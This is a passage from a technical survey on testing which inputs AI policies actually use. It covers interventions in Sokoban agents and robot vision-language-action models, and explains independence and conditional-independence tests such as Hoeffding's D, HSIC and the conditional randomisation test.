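Changing the world means rewiring the lamp, or changing its state in a simulator and rendering the scene again. Shadows and reflections then change to match, so the policy receives an input it could actually encounter. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen altered the scenes in Atari games to test claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. These maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper as the reason for avoiding saliency maps, whose interpretation can be subjective.

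Editing the image is quicker and needs no simulator. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses driving scenes edited with an image generator to test models that write out their reasons before acting. If a policy changes lanes because of a fallen tree, painting out the tree should make it drive straight on. But the generator may leave traces in the image, and the network may react to those instead. A good control is a sham edit, which repaints the same patch of the image without changing the feature. If the action still changes, the repainting caused it.

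Changing a latent and decoding it produces a complete image without hand editing, and it also works for features that nobody has named. De Haan and colleagues checked the Pong digit this way. But the analyst relies on the encoder to have separated the feature from the others, and on the decoder to draw images that the policy treats like real ones.

### Changing hidden activations

Intervening inside the policy, rather than on the image, tests whether the policy uses something it has computed, such as a plan. Bush and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent had learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game.

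The network holds 32 numbers for each square of the grid in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use those numbers to predict whether the agent will later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. For each answer ("up", "down", "left", "right" or "never"), a probe learns a vector of 32 weights. Adding the "never" vector to a square's numbers should make the network represent that the agent will not step onto that square.

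They then made 25 levels by hand with a short route and a long one, and rotated and mirrored them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent entered that route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They made the same number of levels of a second type, in which the two routes were for a box instead of the agent. The table gives the success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five random probes.

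| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random probes are an essential control. Their vectors were about as long as the trained ones, and they made the agent take the longer route in roughly 30% of the levels, so the network's usual behavior is evidently easy to disrupt. The evidence for planning is therefore the gap between the trained and random probes. For the box's route, that gap is very wide in layer 3 but much narrower in layer 1.

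Instead of adding a vector, an analyst can copy activations from another run, which guarantees that the network produces such values. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) sets up this kind of experiment, called an interchange intervention, for a robot arm. It crosses two layouts of two objects with two requests to separate the effects of layout and request, and keeps the robot's state and the random noise the same. Suppose a mug stands on the left and a bowl on the right, and the request is for the mug. The analyst copies some activations from a run with the same request but the objects swapped. If those activations carry the layout, the arm should now reach right, and if they carry only the request, it should still reach left. If the analyst instead copies from a run with the original layout and a request for the bowl, the arm should reach right if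 the activations carry the request and left if they carry only the layout.

### Do robot policies use their instructions?

Vision-language-action models take an image and an instruction, and either is easy to change alone. Many tests use LIBERO, four suites of simulated robot-arm tasks on which good models succeed more than 90% of the time. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven things about these tasks, one at a time, to make 10,030 variants. The table shows success rates in percent for two of the models they tested, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀, and for a newer one, MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

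| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 13.8 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9 | 6.0 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 58.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| Background | 93.3 | 81.4 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| Layout of objects | 74.2 | 68.9 | 82.1 |

These results do not show which inputs the policies use, because they measure success rather than the action. The right movement depends on where the arm starts, so a policy would fail whether it ignored its starting pose or overreacted to it. The categories also differ in difficulty, which is why *RoboSeed* (2026), whose model scored 83.9% on the reworded instructions, warns that comparing categories does not establish causality.

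Rewording the instruction is the least informative change because it leaves the task the same, so a policy that interprets the instruction correctly and one that ignores it should both act as before. Fei and colleagues therefore removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object-task suite. They also changed the goal within the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot still went for the original object.

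Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that models tend to ignore instructions completely. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also removed the instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. Most of the fall came from one suite, in which the scene is always the same and only the instruction identifies the task. Success there fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, so the instruction clearly had an influence. The two studies are hard to reconcile, because Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only in the suite of long tasks, where Fang and colleagues still found 85.0% success. OpenVLA-OFT normally has a separately trained network for each suite, so the network that needs the instruction is probably different from the one that works without it. When the scene already identifies the task, training does little to make a network use the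 instruction.

Fang and colleagues then gave the models instructions for 50 new but feasible tasks in the familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6% of the time. For π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, the rates were 13.2% and 60.9%. Clumsiness could explain failing the new task, but not completing the old one. They then kept the new instructions but removed the object used in the old task. Averaged over three models, success on one group of tasks rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Some of this gain might come from having less clutter on the table, which one could check by removing an uninvolved object instead.

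*LangForce* (2026) compares models trained with and without instructions. On 24 household tasks, the model trained without them had a success rate of 44.6%, against 47.8% for the model trained with them. This shows that the tasks hardly require instructions, but the second model may still use the ones it gets.

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using scenes in which several actions are plausible and only the instruction determines which is right. In one group of tasks, the named object stands among five others of different kinds, so a policy that ignored the instruction and was equally likely to go to any of the six would reach the named one about one time in six. The score gives half a point for reaching the named object and half for lifting it, which distinguishes a robot that goes to the wrong object from one that drops the right one.

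A policy can also respond to the instruction but use it badly. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* describes a pattern in which the policy responds to an instruction by following a familiar trajectory. Changing only the instruction would not reveal this pattern, because the action changes as it should, so the analyst also has to move the object. When Fei and colleagues moved objects, success dropped significantly, whereas adding distracting objects made little difference for several models.

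The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *ManipScope* (2026) gave a robot model called Motus an alternative instruction in 80 test conditions, while holding the image, robot state and noise fixed. The joint commands changed by 0.096 radians (root mean square), or about 5.5 degrees. Turning a half-metre arm by this angle at the shoulder would move the hand about 5 cm. But the commanded position moved only 2.5 mm closer to the newly named target relative to the old one (interval 0.7 to 5.3 mm). The instruction influenced the action, but much of the change seems to have had little to do with the new goal. These are single commands, and small differences could add up over a whole episode.

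### What "setting" a feature means

All of these experiments assume causal consistency, which means that a value has the same effect whether the analyst sets it or it occurs naturally. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, take this assumption from the study of treatments and apply it to the inputs of a trained network, along with the requirement that everyone who receives a treatment receives the same version of it. This is harmless for a number in a table of loan applicants, such as income, because there is only one way to enter it.

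A latent is harder to work with, because an encoder can map many different images to the same value. Suppose one latent measures the amount of red in the lower half of the frame. Among frames with a high value, 60% show a lit brake light, and 40% show an unlit brake light with a red car ahead. The network brakes when the brake light's average brightness is above one half, so it brakes in 60% of frames where the latent is naturally high.

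The analyst now sets the latent high and decodes it. If all these frames share the same latent values, a decoder trained to minimise squared error outputs their average, which shows a faint red car and a lamp at 0.6 of full brightness. The network brakes every time. If 40% of the frames had shown a lit lamp and 60% a red car, it would never have braked. Both results are correct for the decoded image, but neither is "the effect of redness", and it isn't clear that such an effect exists.

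Spirtes and Scheines discussed this difficulty in 2004, calling it ambiguous manipulation. Hernán and Taubman raised it in 2008 about obesity, because there are many ways to change a person's weight and they may not all have the same effect on health. The analyst should state exactly how she set the feature, and try more than one way of setting it. The ambiguity does no harm if the results agree, but if they differ, the feature is too coarse and she should split it, here into the lamp and the car.

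Removing an instruction is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean replacing the instruction with an empty string, padding or a vague "do something", and a network may react differently to each. This could partly explain why Fei and colleagues and Fang and colleagues disagree.

### Unnatural inputs

An intervention can be well defined and still produce an input that the policy would never otherwise receive. In Fang and colleagues' test, removing the instructions cut π₀'s average success from 94.2% to 18.5%. π₀ may need the instruction to identify the task, or an empty instruction may disrupt it. The other experiment points to disruption, because π₀ still completed the old task 45.0% of the time when the instruction asked for a different one. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different sets of tasks. But if missing information were the whole problem, it would be odd for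 π₀ to complete the old task more often with an instruction for a different task than with no instruction.

These experiments usually have to present familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination. The mazes that distinguished agent A from agent B had to be new to A, because the floor and the pill were linked in every maze A had seen. Unfamiliar parts are easier to avoid. The analyst can replace a camera frame with one from another episode instead of a black rectangle, and an instruction with a real one for another task.

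She can also draw the new value from the feature's distribution given the other features. This keeps the input plausible, and the conditional randomisation test applies the same idea to recorded data. But the method fails in the case where the maze experiment was most useful, because the pill in A's training mazes has only one possible position for a given floor, so every draw would return the position it already has.

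A reaction to an impossible input still proves that the network's output depends on the feature, but it is weak evidence of what the network will do on the road. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) focuses on realistic behaviour and allows only inputs that fit a causal model of how the features depend on one another. In its case study on the US food-assistance programme SNAP, ignoring those dependencies more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the model. An engineer who wants to know what the network computes might still count some of the spurious causes as real, because the network did react to them.

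### Two features that each suffice

Suppose a network brakes if the light is on or if it detects a pedestrian. In a scene with both, the network still brakes when the analyst turns off only the light or removes only the pedestrian. Tested one at a time, neither feature seems to affect braking. The network stops braking only when she removes both.

Fei and colleagues found a partial case of this. Several robot models use two cameras, one with an outside view of the scene and one on the wrist. With only the outside camera blacked out, three of these models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. The policies had been using the wrist camera in place of the outside one, so blacking out a single camera understated how much they rely on vision.

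Strobel and colleagues search for such cases systematically. They define a set of features as a cause of an output if changing the whole set changes the output, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and no smaller subset would do the same. In the scene with both the light and the pedestrian, the two together are a cause, but neither is one alone. The number of sets to check grows quickly, since thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, before counting the choices of what to hold fixed. Their algorithm rules out whole groups of possibilities at once and handled models with up to 28 variables within three minutes per case.

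Randomising every feature at once often takes less work. If separate coin tosses set the light and the pedestrian, the network brakes with probability 1 when the light is on and ½ when it is off. This reveals the light's influence without anyone having to guess which other feature to change with it. The same method works on the 50-pixel lamp from the previous section, where blacking out any one pixel changed nothing. When coin tosses set the other 49 pixels, a single pixel determines whether the average passes one half in about 11% of draws.

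Switching each feature on or off by coin toss works badly when any one of many features is enough to produce the action. With ten such features, changing one can affect the action only if the other nine are all off, which happens in an average of 1 in 512 draws. Switching each feature on with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5 raises this chance to 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

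## How independence and conditional-independence tests work

Whether an analyst sets the features or only records them, the data form a table with one row per trial, a column for each feature and a column for the action. An independence test computes a number, the test statistic, from two of these columns, and this number tends to be larger when the columns are dependent. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large under the null hypothesis that the columns are independent. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no higher than a threshold she chose beforehand, usually 0.05.

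### Shuffling the actions

A permutation test gets its p-value by shuffling one column. Suppose a policy brakes for a pedestrian in six separate drives.

| Distance to pedestrian (m) | Brake pressure (%) | Rank of distance | Rank of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 70 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 80 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 3 |
| 25 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns of ranks (Spearman's rho) is −0.94. If pressure were independent of distance, all 720 ways of assigning the six pressures to the six distances would be equally likely. Only 12 of them give a correlation at least this far from zero: the order in which pressure always falls as distance rises, the five orders that differ from it by one swap of neighbours, and the reverses of these six. The p-value is therefore 12/720, or about 0.017.

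Larger samples have too many orderings to list, so the analyst draws, say, 999 random shuffles. If b of them give a statistic at least as large as the one from the original data, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000. The added 1 counts the original ordering.

Shuffling is valid only if the rows are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, and consecutive frames of one drive are not. Suppose two cars in different cities each follow the toy brake-light model, in which pedestrians tend to stay for several steps. The pedestrians in front of one car are unrelated to the other car's braking, but an analyst who shuffles 1,000 consecutive steps and uses the correlation as her statistic will get a p-value below 0.05 nearly half the time. Neighbouring steps are so similar that 1,000 of them carry about as much information as 133 independent ones. Taking one step from each drive avoids the problem.

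A permutation test can also detect only the kinds of dependence its statistic measures. If a policy swerves hard for an obstacle in the middle of the lane and less for one on either side, the correlation between the obstacle's position and the size of the swerve can be zero. Even-Zohar (2020), in the paper accompanying the software package *independence*, points out that all the standard correlation coefficients miss some dependences, no matter how much data the analyst has.

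### Hoeffding's D

Hoeffding (1948), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Independence*, proposed a statistic that also responds to dependences of other shapes. Let F(x, y) be the probability that X ≤ x and Y ≤ y, and let F_X and F_Y be the same functions for each variable alone. Under independence, F(x, y) equals F_X(x)F_Y(y) everywhere. Hoeffding's D is the average squared gap between the two:

D = 30 ∫ [F(x, y) − F_X(x)F_Y(y)]² dF(x, y)

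The dF means that the average runs over pairs (x, y) as often as they occur. For continuous variables the factor of 30 makes D range from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when one variable always rises, or always falls, with the other. (Some sources leave the factor out, so their D never exceeds 1/30.)

To estimate D from n rows, the analyst plots the rows as points and counts how many other points lie to the upper left (a), upper right (b), lower left (c) and lower right (d) of each one. The estimate is

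D̂ = 30 · Σ [a(a−1)d(d−1) + b(b−1)c(c−1) − 2abcd] / [n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)]

In the braking data, only the row at 20 m contributes to the sum. It has a = 3 and d = 2, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12, so D̂ = 30 × 12/720 = 0.5. Of the 720 possible orders, 40 give a value at least this high, so the p-value is 0.056. Rank correlation gave a p-value of 0.017 on the same data. It is more sensitive to a steady rise or fall because it is insensitive to most other patterns.

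Pfrommer and colleagues, who use this test on expert demonstrations, give the range of D̂ as −0.5 to 1. It can be negative because its average is exactly zero when the variables are independent. With five rows, D̂ is −0.5 if one point is in the centre and one is in each quadrant.

Comparing every row with every other takes about N² steps for N rows, but sorting the rows first reduces this to the order of N log N. Even-Zohar's package took 0.6 seconds for a million rows and 86 seconds for a hundred million. The test doesn't require shuffling, at least when there are no ties, because every ranking is equally likely under independence and the distribution of D̂ therefore depends only on N.

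### Actions with few values

Given enough data, Hoeffding's test detects every dependence only if the variables' joint distribution has a density. It has none when one of the variables is a yes-or-no action.

Suppose a policy brakes exactly when a lamp is off, and the lamp is on half the time. If 1 stands for "on" and for "brakes", the only (lamp, action) pairs that occur are (0, 1) and (1, 0). At (0, 1), F is ½ and the product is ½ × 1 = ½, so there is no gap. The same holds at (1, 0). There is a gap at (0, 0), where F is 0 and the product is ¼, but no trial falls there, so D gives it no weight. D is therefore zero, although the lamp determines the action. Bergsma and Dassios (2010), in *A consistent test of independence based on a sign covariance*, trace this example to Hoeffding's own paper.

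Relabelling the action changes D. If 1 means "does not brake", the pairs become (0, 0) and (1, 1), and D is 30 × ½ × (¼)² ≈ 0.94. Software can prevent this by counting ties differently. SAS's *Hoeffding Dependence Coefficient* describes a rule that counts a tie on one variable as half a point and a tie on both as a quarter. Under that rule, D is about 0.12 in a large sample with either labelling.

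D can also miss dependence when actions are continuous. If a deterministic policy computes its action from a single feature, every feature-action pair lies on one curve, and the joint distribution has no density. D still equals 1 if the curve only rises or only falls. But Even-Zohar constructs continuous variables X and Y where Y equals X mod 0.5 two-thirds of the time and D is zero. This is less of a concern when several continuous features influence the action, because they spread the pairs out.

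The usual remedy is a variant from 1961 by Blum, Kiefer and Rosenblatt, in *Distribution Free Tests of Independence Based on the Sample Distribution Function*. It averages the same squared gap over every combination of an x value and a y value, including combinations that never occur together:

R = ∬ [F(x, y) − F_X(x)F_Y(y)]² dF_X(x) dF_Y(y)

For the lamp, each of the four combinations has weight ¼ and only (0, 0) has a gap, so R = ¼ × (¼)² = 1/64. Drton, Han and Shi (2018), in *High-dimensional consistent independence testing with maxima of rank correlations*, note that R is zero only under independence, without assuming continuity. Even-Zohar also found an N log N algorithm for R, which took 3.5 seconds for a million rows. When actions are discrete, the analyst should get the p-value by shuffling, because the standard tables for R assume no ties.

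Bergsma and Dassios propose a simpler coefficient, τ*, based on the pattern that four points form. They prove that it detects every dependence in discrete data, continuous data and mixtures of the two. When the action is binary, testing τ* amounts to comparing the feature's distribution between trials where the policy brakes and trials where it does not.

### Two features that matter only together

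Now suppose a policy brakes when exactly one of two warning lights is on. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. A separate fair coin toss sets each light, so each row below has probability ¼.

| First light | Second light | Action |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | does not brake |
| off | on | brakes |
| on | off | brakes |
| on | on | does not brake |

The policy brakes in half the trials with the first light on and in half the trials with it off. The action is therefore independent of the first light and, by symmetry, of the second, so a test of plain independence between the action and either light can't detect that light's influence at any sample size. But once the second light is fixed, the first determines the action. Setting every feature at random revealed both inputs of the network that braked for a light or a pedestrian, but here it works only if the analyst also examines the two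 lights together.

To do so, she splits the trials by the second light and shuffles the actions within each group. Suppose there are 12 trials, 6 in each group, with the first light on in 3 of each 6. For each group, she takes the absolute difference in braking rate between trials with the first light on and trials with it off, then adds the two results to get her statistic. In the real data the differences are +1 in one group and −1 in the other, so the statistic is 2, the maximum. Without the absolute values, they would have cancelled. Within a group, 2 of the 20 possible shuffles give an absolute difference of 1, so the probability that shuffling gives a total of 2 is (2/20)² = 0.01.

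The independence also depends on the second light being on half the time. If it is on 60% of the time, the policy brakes in 60% of trials with the first light off and 40% of trials with the first light on, and a plain independence test can detect the difference.

Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that splitting works whenever the conditioning variable is discrete. Such a test can keep its false positive rate under the chosen threshold at any sample size and still detect any dependence given enough data. In practice, the groups become too small to shuffle. Ten binary features make 1,024 groups, so a thousand trials leave about one per group.

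### Comparing what is left over

A continuous conditioning variable Z, such as speed, almost never takes the same value twice, so the analyst can't group trials by its value. She can instead predict the feature and the action from Z and check whether the prediction errors (residuals) are related.

Partial correlation does this with straight-line predictions. For a feature X and an action A,

ρ(X, A | Z) = [ρ(X, A) − ρ(X, Z)ρ(A, Z)] / √[(1 − ρ(X, Z)²)(1 − ρ(A, Z)²)]

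If a feature's correlation with speed is 0.9, the action's correlation with speed is 0.8, and the correlation between the feature and the action is 0.72, then the partial correlation between the feature and the action given speed is zero, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To get a p-value from an estimated partial correlation r, the analyst computes ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] × √(n − k − 3), where n is the number of trials and k is the number of conditioning variables, and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. With r = 0.3, 50 trials and one conditioning variable, the result is 2.10 and the p-value is 0.036.

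Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, note that zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian. Otherwise, partial correlation can be zero for variables that are conditionally dependent, or nonzero for variables that are conditionally independent. As an example of the second error, Z could be the car's offset from the centre of its lane, with a standard normal distribution, and the feature and the action could each equal Z² plus separate noise of variance 1. The feature and the action are independent given Z, but their partial correlation is 0.67 because it adjusts only for a straight-line dependence on Z, and theirs is U-shaped.

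Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure, published in 2020, replaces the straight line with any regression method, such as a neural network. It works in three steps:

1. Predict the feature from Z and the action from Z, and take the residuals.
2. Multiply the two residuals of each trial to get Rᵢ.
3. Compute T = √n × (mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ) and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

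In the lane example, a flexible regression learns the curve and the false dependence goes away. Small errors in the two regressions do limited harm because bias comes only from their product. The theory requires the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size.

Both methods miss the XOR policy. Given only the second light, the best prediction is ½ for both the first light and the action. Every residual is therefore +½ or −½. The product of the two residuals is +¼ in half the trials and −¼ in the other half, so it averages zero.

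### Kernels and nearest neighbours

Kernel tests compare trials in pairs. A kernel measures similarity; one example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. For n trials, the analyst fills one n × n table with the similarities in the feature and another with the similarities in the action, then centres each so that its rows and columns average zero. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), from Gretton and colleagues, multiplies the two tables entry by entry and sums the products. The sum is large when trials with similar feature values also have similar actions. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the population value of HSIC is zero only if the feature and the action are independent. The analyst gets the p-value by shuffling or, as Zhang and colleagues show, by simulating a weighted sum of squared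 normal variables.

Zhang and colleagues' conditional version first removes whatever Z can predict, using kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve and penalises complicated ones. The regression yields a matrix ε(K_Z + εI)⁻¹, where K_Z is the centred similarity table for Z and ε is a small number that sets the penalty. Multiplying the other tables by this matrix on both sides leaves only what Z does not predict, and the statistic again adds up the products.

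They also compute the feature's table from X and Z together instead of X alone, which lets the test detect XOR. If the lights are coded as 0 and 1, the product (x − ½)(z − ½) is a function of both lights that cannot be predicted from the second light, and it determines the action.

The test's main weakness is its p-value, which relies on a large-sample approximation. Sutherland reports that the original paper's proof sketch for it is incorrect, and one of the paper's authors has acknowledged this. The sketch applies a property of the exact regressions to estimated ones. The test can also be slow, because it inverts an n × n matrix, which takes time roughly proportional to n³.

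Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, measures the dependence in units of information. Conditional mutual information is the average of

log [ p(x, a | z) / (p(x | z) p(a | z)) ]

and is zero only under conditional independence. For the XOR policy it is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the ordinary mutual information between the action and either light is zero.

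The estimate needs no formula for the densities. For each trial, the analyst finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the space of x, a and z. She then counts the trials that lie within this distance when she ignores x, when she ignores a, and when she looks only at z. Writing n_az, n_xz and n_z for these counts, the estimate is

ψ(k) + average of [ψ(n_z) − ψ(n_xz) − ψ(n_az)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm. To get a p-value, Runge exchanges feature values only between trials with similar z. This breaks any direct link between feature and action but roughly preserves the link between feature and z. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) treats such exchanges as a form of adaptive binning, in which the data determine how the trials are grouped. 

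In Runge's experiments, this test's false-positive rate was closer to the intended rate than that of kernel tests with formula-based p-values, and its power was the same or higher. But its running time rises more steeply with sample size and dimension, and nearest neighbours are no longer close when z has many dimensions. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a line, an interval that holds five of them covers 0.5% of the range. In ten dimensions, a cube that holds five has sides 59% as long as the range. Exchanging feature values between such distant neighbours also breaks the link between the feature and z, which can produce false positives.

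All these methods need some assumption about the data, because for continuous variables no test can both control false positives and detect every conditional dependence.

### The conditional randomisation test

The conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues (2018) requires the analyst to know how the feature X is distributed given everything else, Z, but not how the action depends on Z.

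1. Choose any statistic T that measures how strongly the action depends on X given Z, and compute it on the real data.
2. For each trial, draw a new value of X from its known distribution given that trial's Z, without looking at the action.
3. Compute T again with the new column in place of the real one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B redrawn columns.
5. If b of the redrawn columns give a T at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

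Under the null hypothesis, the real column comes from the same distribution as the redrawn ones, so the real T is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. With B = 99, the p-value is then 0.05 or less in at most 5% of experiments, regardless of the number of trials. A poor choice of T makes the test less likely to detect a dependence but does not add false positives. T can even be how much a neural network's predictions of the action improve when the network also receives X.

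The required distribution is usually unknown for recorded data, but an analyst who sets the feature by coin toss knows it exactly. The test then requires no assumptions about the scenes or the policy, even if the policy is a network with billions of parameters.

For the XOR policy, 12 trials can be enough. Suppose the second light is on in 6 of them and off in the other 6. Within each group of 6, we count the trials in which the action matches the first light and the trials in which it does not, and keep the larger count. T is the sum of the two counts we keep. The real data give 6 + 6 = 12. In a redrawn column, the six coin tosses in a group all match or all fail to match with probability 2/64, so T reaches 12 with probability (2/64)² = 1/1,024.

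She has to redraw the feature the same way she originally set it. If she tossed one coin per drive, she must redraw once per drive, not once per frame. Z can include only things that were settled before the toss. The car's speed a second later, for example, may depend on the light, in which case the light's two values are no longer equally likely given that speed.

The analyst's choice of distribution matters little, as long as every value has some chance. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) proves the corresponding result for the effect of a robot's action on an object. In a given situation, a dependence that appears under one random choice of actions appears under every random choice that gives all actions some probability. By the same reasoning, if the analyst holds the other features fixed, using a biased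 coin to set the light changes how many trials she needs but not whether there is an effect to find.

An analyst who has only recordings must estimate the distribution from which she redraws an input, and a bad estimate produces false positives. In the toy brake-light model, the light is on in 90% of the steps with a pedestrian and 2.5% of those without. If she redrew the light as on with probability 0.2 at every step, whether or not there was a pedestrian, she would remove its link with the pedestrian and wrongly conclude that the light influences the expert.

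Much recent work therefore tries to learn the distribution more accurately. Earlier versions used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (2026) cites newer tests based on diffusion models, score-based generative models and transport maps. Diffusion and score-based models generate samples by removing noise step by step. A transport map transforms one distribution into another, and can turn a conditional-independence test into a plain independence test. None of these tests has the exact guarantee that a coin toss gives, because a learned distribution is only approximate.

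### Images

Most of these tests cannot take a whole image as a variable. In *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a network to reduce the image to a short vector, then run a conditional-independence test on the vector. They tried kernel, nearest-neighbour, permutation and prediction-based tests. Applying the method to brain scans and personality traits from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, they confirmed several earlier findings of no association.

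If the image is independent of the action given Z, so is any vector that a fixed network computes from the image. Dependence between the vector and the action given Z is therefore evidence that the image and the action are dependent given Z. A test on the vector can miss such dependence, because the network may have discarded the relevant detail. The network must not have been trained on the actions under test, because it could fit chance patterns in them that would appear in the test as dependence.

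Conditioning on an image is riskier, because the vector may omit a confounder such as the pedestrian.

Prediction-based tests check whether a model predicts the action better with the feature than without it, and they handle long vectors well. But many of them compare only average actions, so they test conditional mean independence, the subject of *Testing Conditional Mean Independence* (2026). Such tests miss a feature that makes a policy swerve left half the time and right the other half, because the swerves average out.

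### Choosing a test

In *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) write that the assumption that tests give correct results is arguably the most fragile one in causal discovery, and that analysts can improve those results mainly through their choice of test. An analyst who can set the feature at random should normally use the conditional randomisation test. The other tests are mainly for recorded data.

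| Test | Data | Main assumption | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Any two variables | Rows are interchangeable under the null hypothesis | Detects only what its statistic measures |
| Hoeffding's D | Two ordered variables | Joint distribution has a density | Can miss dependence when actions are discrete |
| Blum–Kiefer–Rosenblatt R | Two ordered variables, discrete or continuous | Independent rows | Ties require a p-value from shuffling |
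| Permutation within groups | Discrete conditioning variables | Rows are interchangeable within each group | Groups become too small |
| Partial correlation | Continuous variables | Linear relations, Gaussian noise | Misses XOR; false positives from curved relations |
| Generalised covariance measure | Numerical feature and action | Accurate regressions on Z | Misses XOR |
| HSIC | Anything with a similarity measure | Independent rows, suitable kernel | Tests only plain independence |
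| Kernel conditional test | Continuous variables | Accurate kernel regressions | Approximate p-value; slow on large samples |
| Nearest-neighbour conditional mutual information | Continuous variables | Trials with similar z are close enough to exchange | Many conditioning variables |
| Conditional randomisation test | Any | Known distribution of the feature given the rest | False positives if that distribution is wrong |
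| Image network followed by a conditional test | Images | Network did not learn from the tested actions | Misses details that the network discards |

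## Testing recorded behaviour, and the faithfulness assumption

Sometimes an investigator cannot intervene and has only records, such as last year's camera images and a network's outputs for them, or a log of what a human driver saw and did. The tests in the previous section can show that a feature and an action in these records are dependent. Concluding that the policy uses the feature also requires assumptions about how the records were produced, and concluding that it does not use the feature requires stronger assumptions.

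### From dependence to use

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the first inference for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" to an image. They start from Reichenbach's common cause principle that if two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or a third causes both. Let X be a feature of the image and P the network's output.

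1. X and P are dependent even among images with the same ground truth, meaning the same correct label.
2. The network computes P after the image is complete, so P cannot cause X.
3. Nothing except the ground truth causes both X and P.
4. The ground truth cannot explain a dependence among images that share it.
5. Therefore X causes P.

Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, shows why the label, here a player's position, has to be held fixed, using the weights and 40-yard sprint times of ten linemen and ten wide receivers in American football. Linemen are heavy and slow, so weight and sprint time have a correlation of 0.94 over all 20 players. A classifier that uses only weight will therefore give outputs that also correlate with sprint time. Within each position, weight and sprint time are almost uncorrelated (−0.11 for linemen and 0.06 for receivers), so the link between the output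 and sprint time almost disappears, while the link with weight remains.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. The ground truth can connect X to P in two ways. First, it affects the training images and so the network's weights, but a trained network has the same weights for every image, so this cannot make P vary with X. Second, it affects the image's other features, which the network may use. Holding the label fixed removes this second connection only if those features are unrelated to X within each class.

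Reimers and colleagues guarantee this by definition, because the "other" features in their causal graph are only those independent of X. Few real features are so independent. In one of Reimers's examples, a classifier uses an object's volume. Taller objects usually have more volume, so a test of height will find a dependence even if the network doesn't use height itself. He suggests subtracting the average height of objects with the same volume from each object's height, and testing the remainder.

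*Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019) gives the general requirement. Two quantities that do not affect each other are independent given their complete common cause, which is the union of all their common causes. A label is seldom the complete common cause, since lighting, camera and distance to the object also affect many features at once. In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) accept a weaker conclusion than step 5. They take a positive result to mean only that information contained in the feature reaches the prediction, not that changing the feature would change the prediction.

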